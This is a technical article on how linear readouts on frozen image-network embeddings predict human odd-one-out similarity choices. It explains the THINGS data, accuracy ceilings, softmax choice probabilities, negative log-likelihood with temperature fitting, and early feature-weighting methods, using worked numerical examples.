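# Predicting human similarity judgments from neural network representations: linear readouts and negative log-likelihood

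## The odd-one-out task, the human data and the frozen networks

Cognitive scientists study how people organise objects in the mind partly by asking them which things seem alike. Someone might say, for example, that a cat is more like a dog than like a candelabra. With enough such judgments, researchers can estimate how similar people find different objects. They can also measure similarity in an artificial neural network trained on images, which turns each picture into a list of numbers, by comparing the lists for different pictures. Researchers want to know how closely the network's similarities match human judgments, and whether some ways of training a network improve the match.

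Researchers usually take a trained network, leave it unchanged, and use some of the human judgments to fit a linear map (a linear readout, or linear probe) on the network's lists of numbers. They then predict judgments that were not used in the fitting. They score the predictions by accuracy, the share of choices predicted correctly, or by negative log-likelihood, which depends on how much probability the prediction gave to each person's choice.

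### Embeddings and similarity

An image network processes a picture in layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers to the next. The numbers at one late layer are the picture's embedding, or representation. If that layer has p units, the embedding is a point in p-dimensional space, and 1,854 photographs become a table of 1,854 rows and p columns. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared many networks with human similarity judgments and found that earlier layers matched those judgments less well than the top layers did.

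A frozen network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed after training. Its embeddings therefore reflect only what the network learned from its own task, and a good match with people cannot come from adjusting the weights to fit human judgments. A linear map fitted on top does learn from those judgments, so it could account for some of the match.

Researchers measure the similarity of two embeddings x and y in one of two ways. The dot product multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

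x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₚyₚ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Only the angle between the embeddings then matters, and the value lies between −1 and 1. The cosine and the dot product can disagree about which pair is most similar. For example, suppose three images have embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (3, 1) and C = (3, 4). The cosine is 0.95 for A and B, 0.82 for B and C, and 0.60 for A and C, so A and B are the closest pair. The dot products for the same pairs are 3, 13 and 3, so B and C are the closest, largely because both embeddings are long.

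### One trial

Most of the human evidence comes from the triplet odd-one-out task. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, ran it on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw three photographs of objects side by side and clicked the one that seemed the odd one out. The next trial began half a second later. The researchers told participants to focus on the object and gave no criterion for oddness. The median response time was about 2.8 seconds.

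A person who picks the odd one out of three images also picks the pair they judge most similar. The answer is obvious for some triplets, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not for others, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra.

The odd-one-out task only asks people to choose among three images, so it needs no shared rating scale. A more direct method is to show two images and ask people to rate how similar they are, but people use scales differently, and one person's 5 may be another's 7. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, a paper on ways of collecting similarity judgments, add that one person's use of the scale may also drift over a long session, since earlier ratings are no longer in view. Rating every pair also takes 4,950 trials for 100 items, and more than 1.7 million for 1,854.

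Other choice tasks avoid scales too. In some, the participant sees a reference image and picks the candidate most like it. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) speculate in *VICE*, a paper on learning embeddings from triplet choices, that people may then rank the candidates only by the reference's most prominent feature. They suggest that a triplet without a reference makes people weigh all three pairs, and that a single feature will seldom be relevant to every pair.

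A later comparison is consistent with this. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) collected data from 100 online participants for each of eight similarity tasks. With photographs of natural objects, response-time tasks mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured semantic features, and choice tasks captured both. The differences between tasks were smaller for more abstract stimuli. A network that matches people on one task may therefore match them less well on another, even with the same pictures.

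Whether people pair two images also depends on the third image in the triplet. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) give the example of a tomato in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, the first paper to model these choices. People might pair the tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are more similar. If the other two objects are a lipstick and a rock, people could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because both can be thrown.

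An embedding gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, regardless of the third image. This is enough for the wine example, where milk and wine can have a higher similarity than milk and tomato, but not for cases where the third image changes which features people attend to. Random triplets average over these changes. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the perceived similarity of two images as the probability that people put them together across varying third images.

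### The THINGS choices

The photographs come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts that people can name and picture. It covers animals, food, tools, vehicles, body parts and substances such as sand. The similarity task used one photograph per concept, so we cannot tell from the choices how much people were responding to the concept and how much to the particular photograph.

The first release held about 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people. The 2023 release, which includes the first, holds 4.70 million from 12,340 people. For the 2023 release, Hebart and colleagues collected 5.5 million choices and discarded almost 15% of them, which came from workers who answered too fast, responded too repetitively or gave inconsistent ages.

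The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and people have judged under half a percent of them. Pairs are covered much better, because there are only about 1.7 million of them, each triplet contains three, and Hebart and colleagues chose triplets so that all pairs came up roughly equally often. The average pair appears in about eight triplets, and every pair appears at least once. This makes it possible to estimate an overall similarity structure from a small sample of triplets. But almost every triplet in the main data has only one person's answer, so the data give little indication of how much people would disagree about it.

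### The accuracy ceiling

Random guessing gets 33.3% of the choices right. The upper limit is well short of 100%, because people disagree about the same triplet. To estimate it, Zheng and colleagues gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 extra triplets. A model does best on a triplet by choosing the most popular answer, and its expected accuracy is then the share of people who gave that answer. If 24 of 25 people choose the same object, that share is 0.96, and if the votes split 10, 8 and 7, it is 0.40. The noise ceiling is the average of these shares over all triplets. After quality control, 614 triplets had at least 20 answers each, and these gave a ceiling of 67.3%. In their comparison of networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues use a ceiling of 67.22%, plus or minus about one point, for the first release.

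This method has a slight upward bias because each person's vote helps decide the most popular answer and then counts in its favour. Even if everyone clicked at random, one answer would usually get more than a third of the votes. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, avoid this by leaving one participant out. They use 1,000 triplets, each judged by 30 people. For each triplet, they set aside one person's answer and check whether it matches the majority vote of the other 29. Repeating this for every participant and averaging gives 67.8% agreement.

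This is higher than 67.22% even though the method is stricter, presumably because the repeated triplets and participants were different. Hebart and colleagues report ceilings of 68.91%, 68.74% and 67.67% for three sets of repeats, each with an uncertainty of about one point, so a one-point gap between a model and the ceiling is weak evidence of a real difference. Larger gaps are easier to interpret. For example, a network that predicts 50% of the choices has covered about half the distance from chance to the ceiling.

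The ceiling also applies only to models that make the same prediction for everybody. When Hebart and colleagues showed people a triplet again after 16 to 20 others, people repeated their earlier choice 86.34% of the time. Some will have remembered their first answer, so Hebart and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound on consistency. It still suggests that much of the disagreement comes from differences between people, and that a model with separate predictions for each person could exceed 67%.

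### Zero-shot evaluation

The simplest way to compare a network with these choices requires no fitting. For each triplet, the researcher computes the three pairwise similarities from the frozen embeddings. The network's odd one out is the image left out of the most similar pair, and zero-shot accuracy is the share of triplets on which it matches the person's choice. A linear readout first transforms the embeddings with a matrix W. A softmax then converts the resulting similarities into probabilities so that W can be fitted to human choices.

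Zero-shot accuracy still depends on the choice of similarity measure and layer. Muttenthaler and colleagues use cosine similarity because it nearly always matched or beat the dot product. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, they report the better of two layers, which may give these classifiers a small advantage over networks for which only one layer was considered. Avitan and Golan use the dot product, both with and without fitting. The zero-shot accuracies in the two papers are therefore closely related but not the same quantity.

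### Other human data, and representational similarity analysis

A network might fit the THINGS choices well because of something peculiar to those photographs or that task, so researchers also test on other data. The oldest alternative here is the multi-arrangement task, in which a participant drags small pictures around an area on a computer screen, placing similar ones close together. In the version that Kriegeskorte and Mur designed, the first trial includes the whole set. An algorithm then picks subsets, often pictures that ended up crowded together, and the participant spreads each subset over the full area. Combining the distances gives an estimate of how dissimilar each pair is, and repeating the arrangements can reveal more dimensions of similarity than the two on the screen. Work on networks repeatedly uses two such datasets, one with 118 natural images and one with 144 images of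 48 kinds of object, each with 20 participants.

Data of this sort suit representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe the procedure for brain recordings in *Representational geometry*, and it also applies to networks and behaviour. The researcher obtains a pattern of activity for each image, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of patterns, and correlates this table of dissimilarities with one from another source, such as human judgments. For 144 images, each table has 10,296 distinct pairs. The correlation is often Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the entries. Since both tables have the same images as rows and columns, the researcher does not have to match units of a network to parts of a brain or mind, and the analysis usually fits no parameters. However, RSA gives no probability for an individual choice, so its results cannot be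 converted into a negative log-likelihood.

*Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) introduced ImageNet-HSJ, which covers far more images, all 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. A participant sees one image surrounded by eight others in a grid and selects the two most similar to it, in order. The dataset has 384,277 trials from 5,572 people. Nine random images would mostly be unrelated, so Roads and Love used an algorithm to select the trials they expected to be most informative. Unlike the THINGS trials, these are therefore not a random sample. The central image also serves as a reference, which might narrow people's attention to one feature.

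Levels is smaller and more targeted. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected its odd-one-out choices from 473 people on three types of triplet. Coarse triplets contain objects from broadly different categories, fine-grained triplets contain objects from within one category, and class-boundary triplets test whether people detect where a category ends. The leave-one-out ceilings are 61.92% for coarse triplets, 65.92% for fine-grained triplets and 89.21% for class-boundary triplets, so people agree far more on the last type. A model can score above these ceilings because the target for each triplet is the majority's answer, which is more stable than any one person's.

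### Training objectives

The frozen networks in these comparisons differ in their training objectives, five of which matter most. Only the first objective needs category labels. The middle three are self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from the images themselves.

| Objective | What the network learns to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised labels | Name the category of each image | ImageNet classifiers |
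| Self-supervised contrastive | Give two altered versions of one image similar embeddings, and different images dissimilar ones | SimCLR, MoCo-v2 |
| Self-distillation | Match the output that a slowly updated copy of the network gives for another version of the same image | DINO |
| Masked autoencoding | Reconstruct the hidden patches of an image from the visible ones | MAE |
| Image-text contrastive | Place an image close to its own caption and far from other captions | CLIP, ALIGN |

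Downloadable networks seldom differ only in their training objective. CLIP and ALIGN, for instance, learned from collections of captioned images far larger than the standard ImageNet training set, so if they match human choices better, the reason could be the captions, the number and variety of images, or both.

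## From similarities to choice probabilities, and why they are scored by negative log-likelihood

Zero-shot accuracy depends only on which of the three pairs is most similar, so a lead of 0.01 over the next pair counts the same as a lead of 0.5. But people often disagree about a triplet, so a fuller model of their behaviour would predict how often they choose each image. This requires a rule that turns the three similarities into probabilities and a way to score those probabilities.

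### The softmax choice rule

Let the images be a, b and c, and let S_ab be the similarity of a and b. The probability of picking a as the odd one out depends on how S_bc, the similarity of the remaining pair, compares with S_ab and S_ac:

P(a is the odd one out) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

This is the softmax function. The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the three probabilities add up to one. The temperature T is a positive number.

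The rule has a long history in psychology. Roads and Love use Luce's ratio of strengths, in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. The softmax is the case where the strength of a pair is exp(S/T). Statisticians call the same rule a multinomial logit, as does *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025). Zheng and colleagues applied it to the THINGS choices. They treat each choice as random because one person may answer the same triplet differently on another occasion, and because people differ. Their data pool many people, so the model does not separate these two sources of randomness.

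Dividing one probability by another shows what the rule depends on:

P(c) / P(b) = exp[(S_ab − S_ac) / T]

The choice probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities, and the temperature T sets how strongly. As T approaches zero, the most similar pair's probability approaches one, and as T grows, all three probabilities approach one third. Changing T never changes their order, so accuracy is the same at every temperature.

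A sensible value of the temperature T depends on the scale of the similarities. In the earlier example with embeddings A, B and C, the dot product was 13 for B and C and 3 for the other two pairs, so at T = 1 B and C get a probability of 99.99%. The cosine was 0.95 for A and B, and 0.82 and 0.60 for the other two pairs, so at the same temperature A and B get only 39%. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, they cannot produce a probability above 79% at T = 1, even for a triplet on which everyone agrees. Zheng and colleagues left their embeddings unnormalised partly because dot products can grow large enough to represent an almost certain choice.

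### Negative log-likelihood

Suppose that on trial i the model gave probability qᵢ to the choice that the person actually made. Over N trials, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is

NLL = −(1/N) × (ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N)

A trial adds 0 to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) if the model gave the person's choice a probability of 1, 0.693 if it gave that choice a probability of one half, and ln 3 = 1.099 if it gave all three images equal probability. Lower is better, and a model that always guesses averages 1.099 per trial. Machine-learning papers often call the same quantity cross-entropy. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the trials are independent, the model with the lowest NLL gives the whole set of observed choices the highest probability.

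Here is an example. Let S_ab = 0.8, S_ac = 0.3 and S_bc = 0.2, and suppose that people pick c as the odd one out in 67% of trials, b in 20% and a in 13%. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 2.226, 1.350 and 1.221, which add up to 4.797. The model therefore gives c a probability of 2.226 / 4.797 = 0.464, and gives b and a 0.281 and 0.255. The expected NLL weights each outcome by how often people choose it:

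0.67 × 0.768 + 0.20 × 1.268 + 0.13 × 1.368 = 0.946

At T = 0.1, the same similarities give c a probability of 0.991. The NLL is close to zero on the 67% of trials where people choose c, but it is 5.01 when they choose b and 6.01 when they choose a. The expected NLL is 1.789, far worse than guessing.

| Prediction | P(c) | P(b) | P(a) | Accuracy | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.099 |
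| T = 1 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 25.5% | 67% | 0.946 |
| T = 0.39 | 67.0% | 18.6% | 14.4% | 67% | 0.857 |
| T = 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 67% | 1.789 |
| People's own frequencies | 67% | 20% | 13% | 67% | 0.855 |

The last row shows the best score any model can achieve on this triplet. Its value, 0.855, is the entropy of the human choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. Even if a model's probabilities exactly matched how often people choose each image, it could not predict the next person's choice with certainty.

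### Why honest probabilities score best

To see that nothing can beat the last row, write p for the human frequencies and q for the model's probabilities. The expected NLL splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part is the human entropy, which the model cannot affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It can never be negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p gives

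Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0

The left side is the negative of the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q matches p for every choice. In the example, the divergence is 0.09 at T = 1 and 0.93 at T = 0.1.

A score with this property is called strictly proper. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) defines a scoring rule as proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. A modeller therefore cannot improve the expected NLL by exaggerating or understating the model's confidence. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast that gives c the highest probability has an expected accuracy of 67%.

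Like NLL, the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) defines it as the squared gap between one and the probability of the actual outcome, plus the squares of the other probabilities. On the example triplet, the overconfident prediction at T = 0.1 has a slightly better expected Brier score than guessing (0.651 versus 0.667, where lower is better) but a much worse NLL.

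Unlike NLL, the Brier score also depends on how a model divides probability among the options that were not chosen. If a person chooses c and two models both gave c a probability of 50%, their NLL is the same, but the Brier score is better for a model that split the rest evenly between a and b than for one that gave it all to b. With more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what happened, as *Minimum scoring rule inference* notes. Another reason to prefer it, given in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, is that it is the only score that gives the same result whether independent events are scored together or separately. This fits the use of NLL as a measure of how probable a whole dataset is under a model.

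### Fitting the temperature

The rows for T = 1 and T = 0.1 use identical similarities, yet one prediction scores better than guessing and the other scores worse. Raw NLL therefore depends on both whether the network's similarities resemble human ones and whether their scale gives suitable probabilities. Training a network to classify images does not optimize that scale for the odd-one-out task.

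The usual remedy is to choose the T that minimises NLL. At this T, the derivative of NLL with respect to 1/T is zero, which means that the average similarity of the pairs people chose equals the average predicted from the model's probabilities. In the example, the pairs people chose have an average similarity of 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.3 + 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.622. The model predicts the same average when T is about 0.39, which lowers NLL to 0.857.

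After fitting T, the remaining gap of about 0.001 above the floor comes from the similarities themselves rather than their arbitrary scale. Changing T stretches or compresses the differences between similarities but cannot change the proportions of those differences, which make the predicted probability slightly too low for b and slightly too high for a. Fitting T also guarantees that a model does no worse than guessing on the data used for the fit, because a very large T makes all choices equally probable.

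Halving T from 0.39 raises the example's NLL to 1.029, while doubling it raises the NLL only to 0.916. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds a related asymmetry for forecasts with two outcomes. When two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the more cautious one gets the better logarithmic score.

A linear readout multiplies every embedding by W, so doubling every entry of W quadruples every dot product, which has the same effect as dividing T by four. Avitan and Golan therefore keep T constant while they fit W. They adjust T afterwards, though for their simulations they match it to the variability of human answers instead of minimising NLL.

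The penalty that keeps W small also makes the predictions less confident. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their comparison of networks, minimise NLL plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. A larger λ shrinks W, which brings the similarities closer together. Avitan and Golan point out that too large a penalty of this kind pulls the predictions towards equal probabilities. They instead use a penalty that pulls W towards a multiple of the identity matrix, so a heavily penalised readout reverts to the network's original similarities.

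Temperature can also be chosen by criteria other than NLL. In an appendix, Muttenthaler and colleagues rescaled the raw dot products of each network, trying values equivalent to temperatures from 1 to 100,000, and compared three criteria. Expected calibration error gave the clearest optimum. It groups triplets by the probability of the model's top choice and measures how far that probability is from how often the choice is right. The KL divergence from the predictions of VICE, an embedding fitted directly to human choices, levelled off without a clear optimum. The Jensen–Shannon distance was numerically unstable, probably because some probabilities were close to zero. Calibration error alone is not enough to compare networks. A model that gives every image a probability of one third is right one third of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated even though it has learned nothing and its NLL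 is 1.099.

### Training on NLL and reporting accuracy

Fitting a readout by accuracy would be difficult. Accuracy changes only when a different pair becomes the most similar, so a small change in W usually leaves it unchanged and gives an optimisation algorithm no direction to move in. NLL changes smoothly with W. On a single trial, its derivative with respect to the similarity of the chosen pair is −(1 − q)/T, where q is the probability the model gave to that choice. For each of the other two pairs, the derivative is that pair's probability divided by T. A gradient descent step on the similarities therefore raises the similarity of the chosen pair and lowers the other two, and the step is largest when the model gave that choice a low probability. The chain rule then converts these derivatives into a gradient with respect to W.

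NLL also uses information from near-ties. Suppose that people choose as before, but a model has S_ab = 0.51, S_ac = 0.50 and S_bc = 0.20. At T = 1, its expected NLL is 1.044 and its accuracy is 67%. Swapping the first two similarities barely changes the model's predicted probabilities, so NLL rises only to 1.049, but accuracy drops to 20%. Accuracy also does not improve when a model's preference for the right pair goes from weak to strong.

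Over many trials, accuracy and NLL often improve together. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied this relationship in language models that predict people's survey answers and their choices in psychology experiments. They evaluated 85 models trained with different amounts of computing power. On the psychology experiments, the models' loss, a likelihood-based measure, fell steadily as computing power increased, and a straight line on logarithmic axes explained 97% of the variation. They then used 35 other models, some of them much larger, to fit a straight line or an S-shaped curve relating loss to accuracy. On the flat parts of an S-shaped curve, loss can improve while accuracy barely changes. These fits are specific to particular tasks and groups of models, so they can't be used to convert a published accuracy for an image network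 into an NLL.

Accuracy is easy to interpret, needs no fitted temperature, and penalizes a confidently wrong prediction no more than any other mistake. Many researchers therefore fit with NLL but report accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues and Avitan and Golan do this with the THINGS choices. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, with choices made with an extra context image present. These accuracies measure how often the fitted models ranked the right pair first, but not how good their probabilities were.

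### Why the choices must be held out

A readout with a full square W has about 590,000 parameters if the embedding has 768 entries, and about 4.2 million if it has 2,048. The first THINGS release has only 1.46 million choices. With so many parameters, a readout can lower its NLL by fitting chance details of the sample, such as one participant's unusual answer.

Most THINGS triplets have only one recorded answer, which makes this problem easy to miss. A sufficiently flexible model could give every recorded answer a probability close to one, bringing its NLL on those answers close to zero, even though other people's answers to the same triplets would still vary. In the worked example, no model can have an expected NLL below 0.855 on new answers, so a training NLL well below that would suggest memorisation.

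Researchers therefore compute NLL on choices that weren't used to fit the model. They also use held-out choices to select the model's settings. Zheng and colleagues set aside 10% of their triplets and chose the strength of their penalty by the NLL on those triplets. Roads and Love similarly used 5% of their trials to choose the number of dimensions in an embedding. Choices used this way have influenced the model, so the final score has to be computed on other choices. Those used to fit T should also be excluded from the final score, although a single number fitted to thousands of choices can overfit only slightly.

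A new test triplet can consist entirely of images that the readout saw in training, and can even repeat some of the same pairs. A good score on such triplets shows that the readout has captured how people see those images, but it might do worse on others. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a stricter split. They divide the objects into two groups, train on triplets from one, test on triplets from the other, and discard every triplet that mixes the two. With two thirds of the objects in the training group, this leaves about 433,000 training triplets and 54,000 test triplets out of 1.46 million.

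### Rare but confident errors

The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If a person makes a choice to which the model gave zero probability, the NLL for the whole dataset is infinite. Less extreme errors can also have a large effect. If a model gives a probability of one in a million to one in every thousand of the choices people made, those choices alone add 0.014 to its average NLL, but they lower its accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

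This severity is useful in some settings, because a forecaster who calls something impossible should be penalized heavily if it happens. But in an online experiment, some surprising answers are slips. If a participant shown a cat, a dog and a candelabra accidentally clicks on the dog as the odd one out, the model with the most sensible similarities may receive the largest penalty. Fitting T reduces such penalties by lowering the model's confidence. But the same temperature applies to every triplet, so a few careless answers can make the model underconfident on the others.

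Overconfidence also makes the average NLL less precise. In the worked example, the variance of the NLL across trials is about 15 times as large at T = 0.1 as at T = 0.39, so a researcher would need about 15 times as many trials to measure the overconfident model's score with the same precision.

### Estimating the entropy floor

The human frequencies are known in the example, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from repeated answers, and small samples make people look more predictable than they are. With one answer per triplet, the estimated entropy is always zero. With two answers, it is zero if they agree and ln 2 = 0.693 if they differ. For frequencies of 67%, 20% and 13%, two answers differ 49% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.34, although the true entropy is 0.855. With 25 answers, the estimate is still about 0.04 too low on average. An estimate that is too low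 could make a model seem further from the floor than it is.

The accuracy ceiling does not determine the entropy floor either. If, on every triplet, 67% of people gave the same answer and the rest split evenly between the other two, the ceiling would be 67% and the average entropy 0.863. If instead everyone agreed on 34% of the triplets and split evenly between two answers on the other 66%, the ceiling would still be 67%, but the average entropy would be 0.457. These are the highest and lowest averages possible with that ceiling, so the ceiling of about 67% for THINGS only narrows the entropy floor to between 0.46 and 0.86.

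The repeated THINGS triplets could narrow this range, but the divergence reported for them is not a safe basis for estimating the floor. In the VICE paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues used these triplets to estimate the distribution of human answers for each triplet, and they report a KL divergence of 0.366 between those distributions and random guessing. This divergence should equal ln 3 minus the human entropy, which would put the average entropy at 0.73. That estimate is probably wrong, because the paper gives the same figure of 0.366 for a set of adjectives on which people agree less, with an accuracy ceiling of 60.7% instead of 67.3%. The figure also equals one third of ln 3 to three decimal places, so it may reflect how the software averaged the divergence.

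### McFadden's R²

An NLL of 0.946 means little to most readers, so some researchers convert it to a scale on which guessing scores zero. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, fit a temperature for each participant and report McFadden's R²:

R² = 1 − NLL_model / NLL_random

For the odd-one-out task, NLL_random is ln 3. In the worked example, R² is 0.14 at T = 1 and 0.22 at T = 0.39. At T = 0.1 it is −0.63, because the model does worse than random guessing. The denominator, NLL_random, is the same for every model tested on the same choices, so R² ranks models exactly as NLL does.

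Demircan and colleagues describe a value of 1 as a theoretically perfect model. To reach it, a model would need an NLL of zero, which means predicting every individual choice with certainty, including the choices on which people disagree. A model that gives everyone the same prediction cannot do this. In the example, the best it can achieve is

1 − 0.855 / 1.099 = 0.22

A model that predicts each person's choices separately could do better, but it would still fall short of 1 because the same person does not always repeat a choice.

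An R² that looks low may therefore be close to the maximum. When the floor is known, a more informative figure is the share of the distance from guessing to the floor that the model has covered:

(ln 3 − NLL_model) / (ln 3 − human entropy)

At T = 1, the example model has an R² of only 0.14 but has covered 63% of this distance. For THINGS as a whole, because the floor is uncertain, the largest possible R² for a shared prediction could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.58.

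The maximum R² also differs between datasets, which makes their R² values hard to compare. In the Levels data, the accuracy ceiling is about 62% for coarse triplets and 89% for class-boundary triplets. By the same reasoning as for THINGS, the maximum R² is at most about 0.52 for the coarse triplets and at least about 0.62 for the class-boundary ones. A network could therefore have a higher R² on class-boundary triplets just because people agree more about them.

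## Early linear readouts: Peterson's feature weights and Attarian's bird judgments

Early linear readouts predicted similarity ratings rather than choices. Researchers fitted them by minimising squared error, which is equivalent to minimising negative log-likelihood if the ratings are normally distributed around the predictions with constant variance. They reported ordinary R², which is the share of variance in the ratings that the predictions explain and differs from McFadden's R².

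### One weight per feature

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, collected similarity ratings for 120 photographs of animals. Online participants rated pairs from 0 (not similar at all) to 10 (very similar), and each of the 7,140 pairs received ten ratings. The researchers compared the average ratings with the dot products of frozen embeddings from three ImageNet classifiers. The dot products explained 32% of the variance in the ratings for CaffeNet, 35% for GoogLeNet and 43% for VGG.

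A dot product gives every feature the same weight, even though some features matter more to a classifier than to a person. ImageNet has 120 categories of dog, for instance, so a classifier trained on it needs features that separate the breeds, but the animal photographs included no dogs. Peterson and colleagues therefore gave each feature k its own weight:

s_ij = w₁f_i1f_j1 + w₂f_i2f_j2 + … + w_pf_ipf_jp

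Here f_ik is the value of feature k for image i, and s_ij is the predicted similarity of images i and j. The prediction is linear in the weights, so fitting them is a regression problem. The VGG layer they used has 4,096 features, more than half the number of pairs, so they limited overfitting with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. They chose λ by six-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into six parts, fitted the weights on five, predicted the sixth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set.

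Weights can change which image is the odd one out. Suppose three images have embeddings a = (0.6, 0.9), b = (0.9, 0.1) and c = (0, 1). Without weights, the dot products are

a · b = 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63, a · c = 0 + 0.90 = 0.90, b · c = 0 + 0.10 = 0.10

The most similar pair is a and c, so b is the odd one out. Weights of 2 and 0.5 double the first product in each sum and halve the second:

a · b = 1.08 + 0.045 = 1.125, a · c = 0.45, b · c = 0.05

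After weighting, a and b are the closest pair, and c is the odd one out. The softmax at T = 1 gives c a probability of 54.0%, up from 34.5% before weighting. If a person had picked c, the NLL for the trial would have fallen from 1.064 to 0.615.

On the animal ratings, weighting the features raised R² to 0.69 for CaffeNet, 0.72 for GoogLeNet and 0.84 for VGG. When the researchers shuffled the features and repeated the fit, R² stayed below 0.01, so the gain did not come merely from having thousands of weights. However, a classifier trained to tell 19 kinds of animal apart did worse with the reweighted VGG features than with the original ones.

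### New pairs, new images and new domains

In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) extended their earlier work to six sets of 120 images, with 428,400 ratings from more than 1,200 people. They tested four classifiers (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet) and BiGAN, a network trained without labels. VGG matched the ratings best on every set, and BiGAN did worse than older, hand-designed image features.

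Ordinary cross-validation holds out pairs, and each image in a test pair also appears in about 99 training pairs. The researchers therefore added a stricter control in which no image appeared in both sets. These are the R² values for VGG:

| Image set | No weights | Weights, new pairs | Weights, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
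| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Averaged over the six sets, weighting the features raised R² from 0.37 to 0.68 on new pairs but only to 0.49 on images not used in the fit, a gain about two fifths as large.

Weights fitted to one set predicted similarity ratings for the others poorly. Weights fitted to animals, for example, explained 2% of the variance for furniture. In all 30 combinations of training set and test set, the transferred weights did worse than the unweighted network. This may be because each set varies along only a few of the network's features, so its ratings give little information about how to weight the rest.

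Fitting the same weights to all six sets together worked much better, raising R² from 0.30 to 0.60. Peterson and colleagues also report scores of 0.53 to 0.63 for weights trained on five sets and tested on the sixth, but these are hard to interpret. The score with fruits left out is 0.63, higher than the 0.53 for weights fitted to fruits themselves. The lowest score comes from leaving out animals, the easiest set to predict. This pattern would be less surprising if the scores were for the five training sets.

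A category-learning experiment with 2,880 people provides better evidence that the weights captured something general. The researchers grouped new images into categories by their predicted similarity, with or without the weights, and asked people to learn the categories by trial and error. People learned the categories more accurately when they were based on weighted similarities.

In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) fitted non-negative weights of this kind to similarity ratings of 60 bird and 60 plane images. They then used the weighted features in models of 302,778 decisions about whether a small image showed a bird or a plane, and scored the models by log-likelihood. The weights improved the scores of the simplest models at two of the network's three layers, but made the most flexible models worse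 at all three. The researchers attribute this to the weights nearly eliminating most dimensions, including some that people use for categorising. A readout that matches similarity ratings better may therefore predict other behaviour less well.

### Diagonal, thin and full maps

Later readouts multiply each embedding by a matrix W. If the rows of X are the embeddings, the rows of XW are the transformed embeddings, and the table of similarities is

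S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ = X W Wᵀ Xᵀ

Peterson's method is close to the case where W is diagonal. A diagonal matrix multiplies each feature by one number, and the square of that number is the feature's weight w. The match is not exact because Peterson and colleagues allowed negative weights, and the square of a real number cannot be negative.

A thin rectangular W has fewer columns than rows. Each of its output dimensions is a weighted sum of all the original features, and the number of columns sets how many output dimensions there are. A full W has as many outputs as inputs and can mix the features in any way. For an embedding with 768 features, the sizes are:

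| Form of W | Entries | Distinct parameters | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 768 | 768 | Stretch or shrink each feature |
| Thin, ten outputs | 7,680 | 7,635 | Combine features into ten new ones |
| Full | 589,824 | 295,296 | Stretch, shrink and mix features freely |

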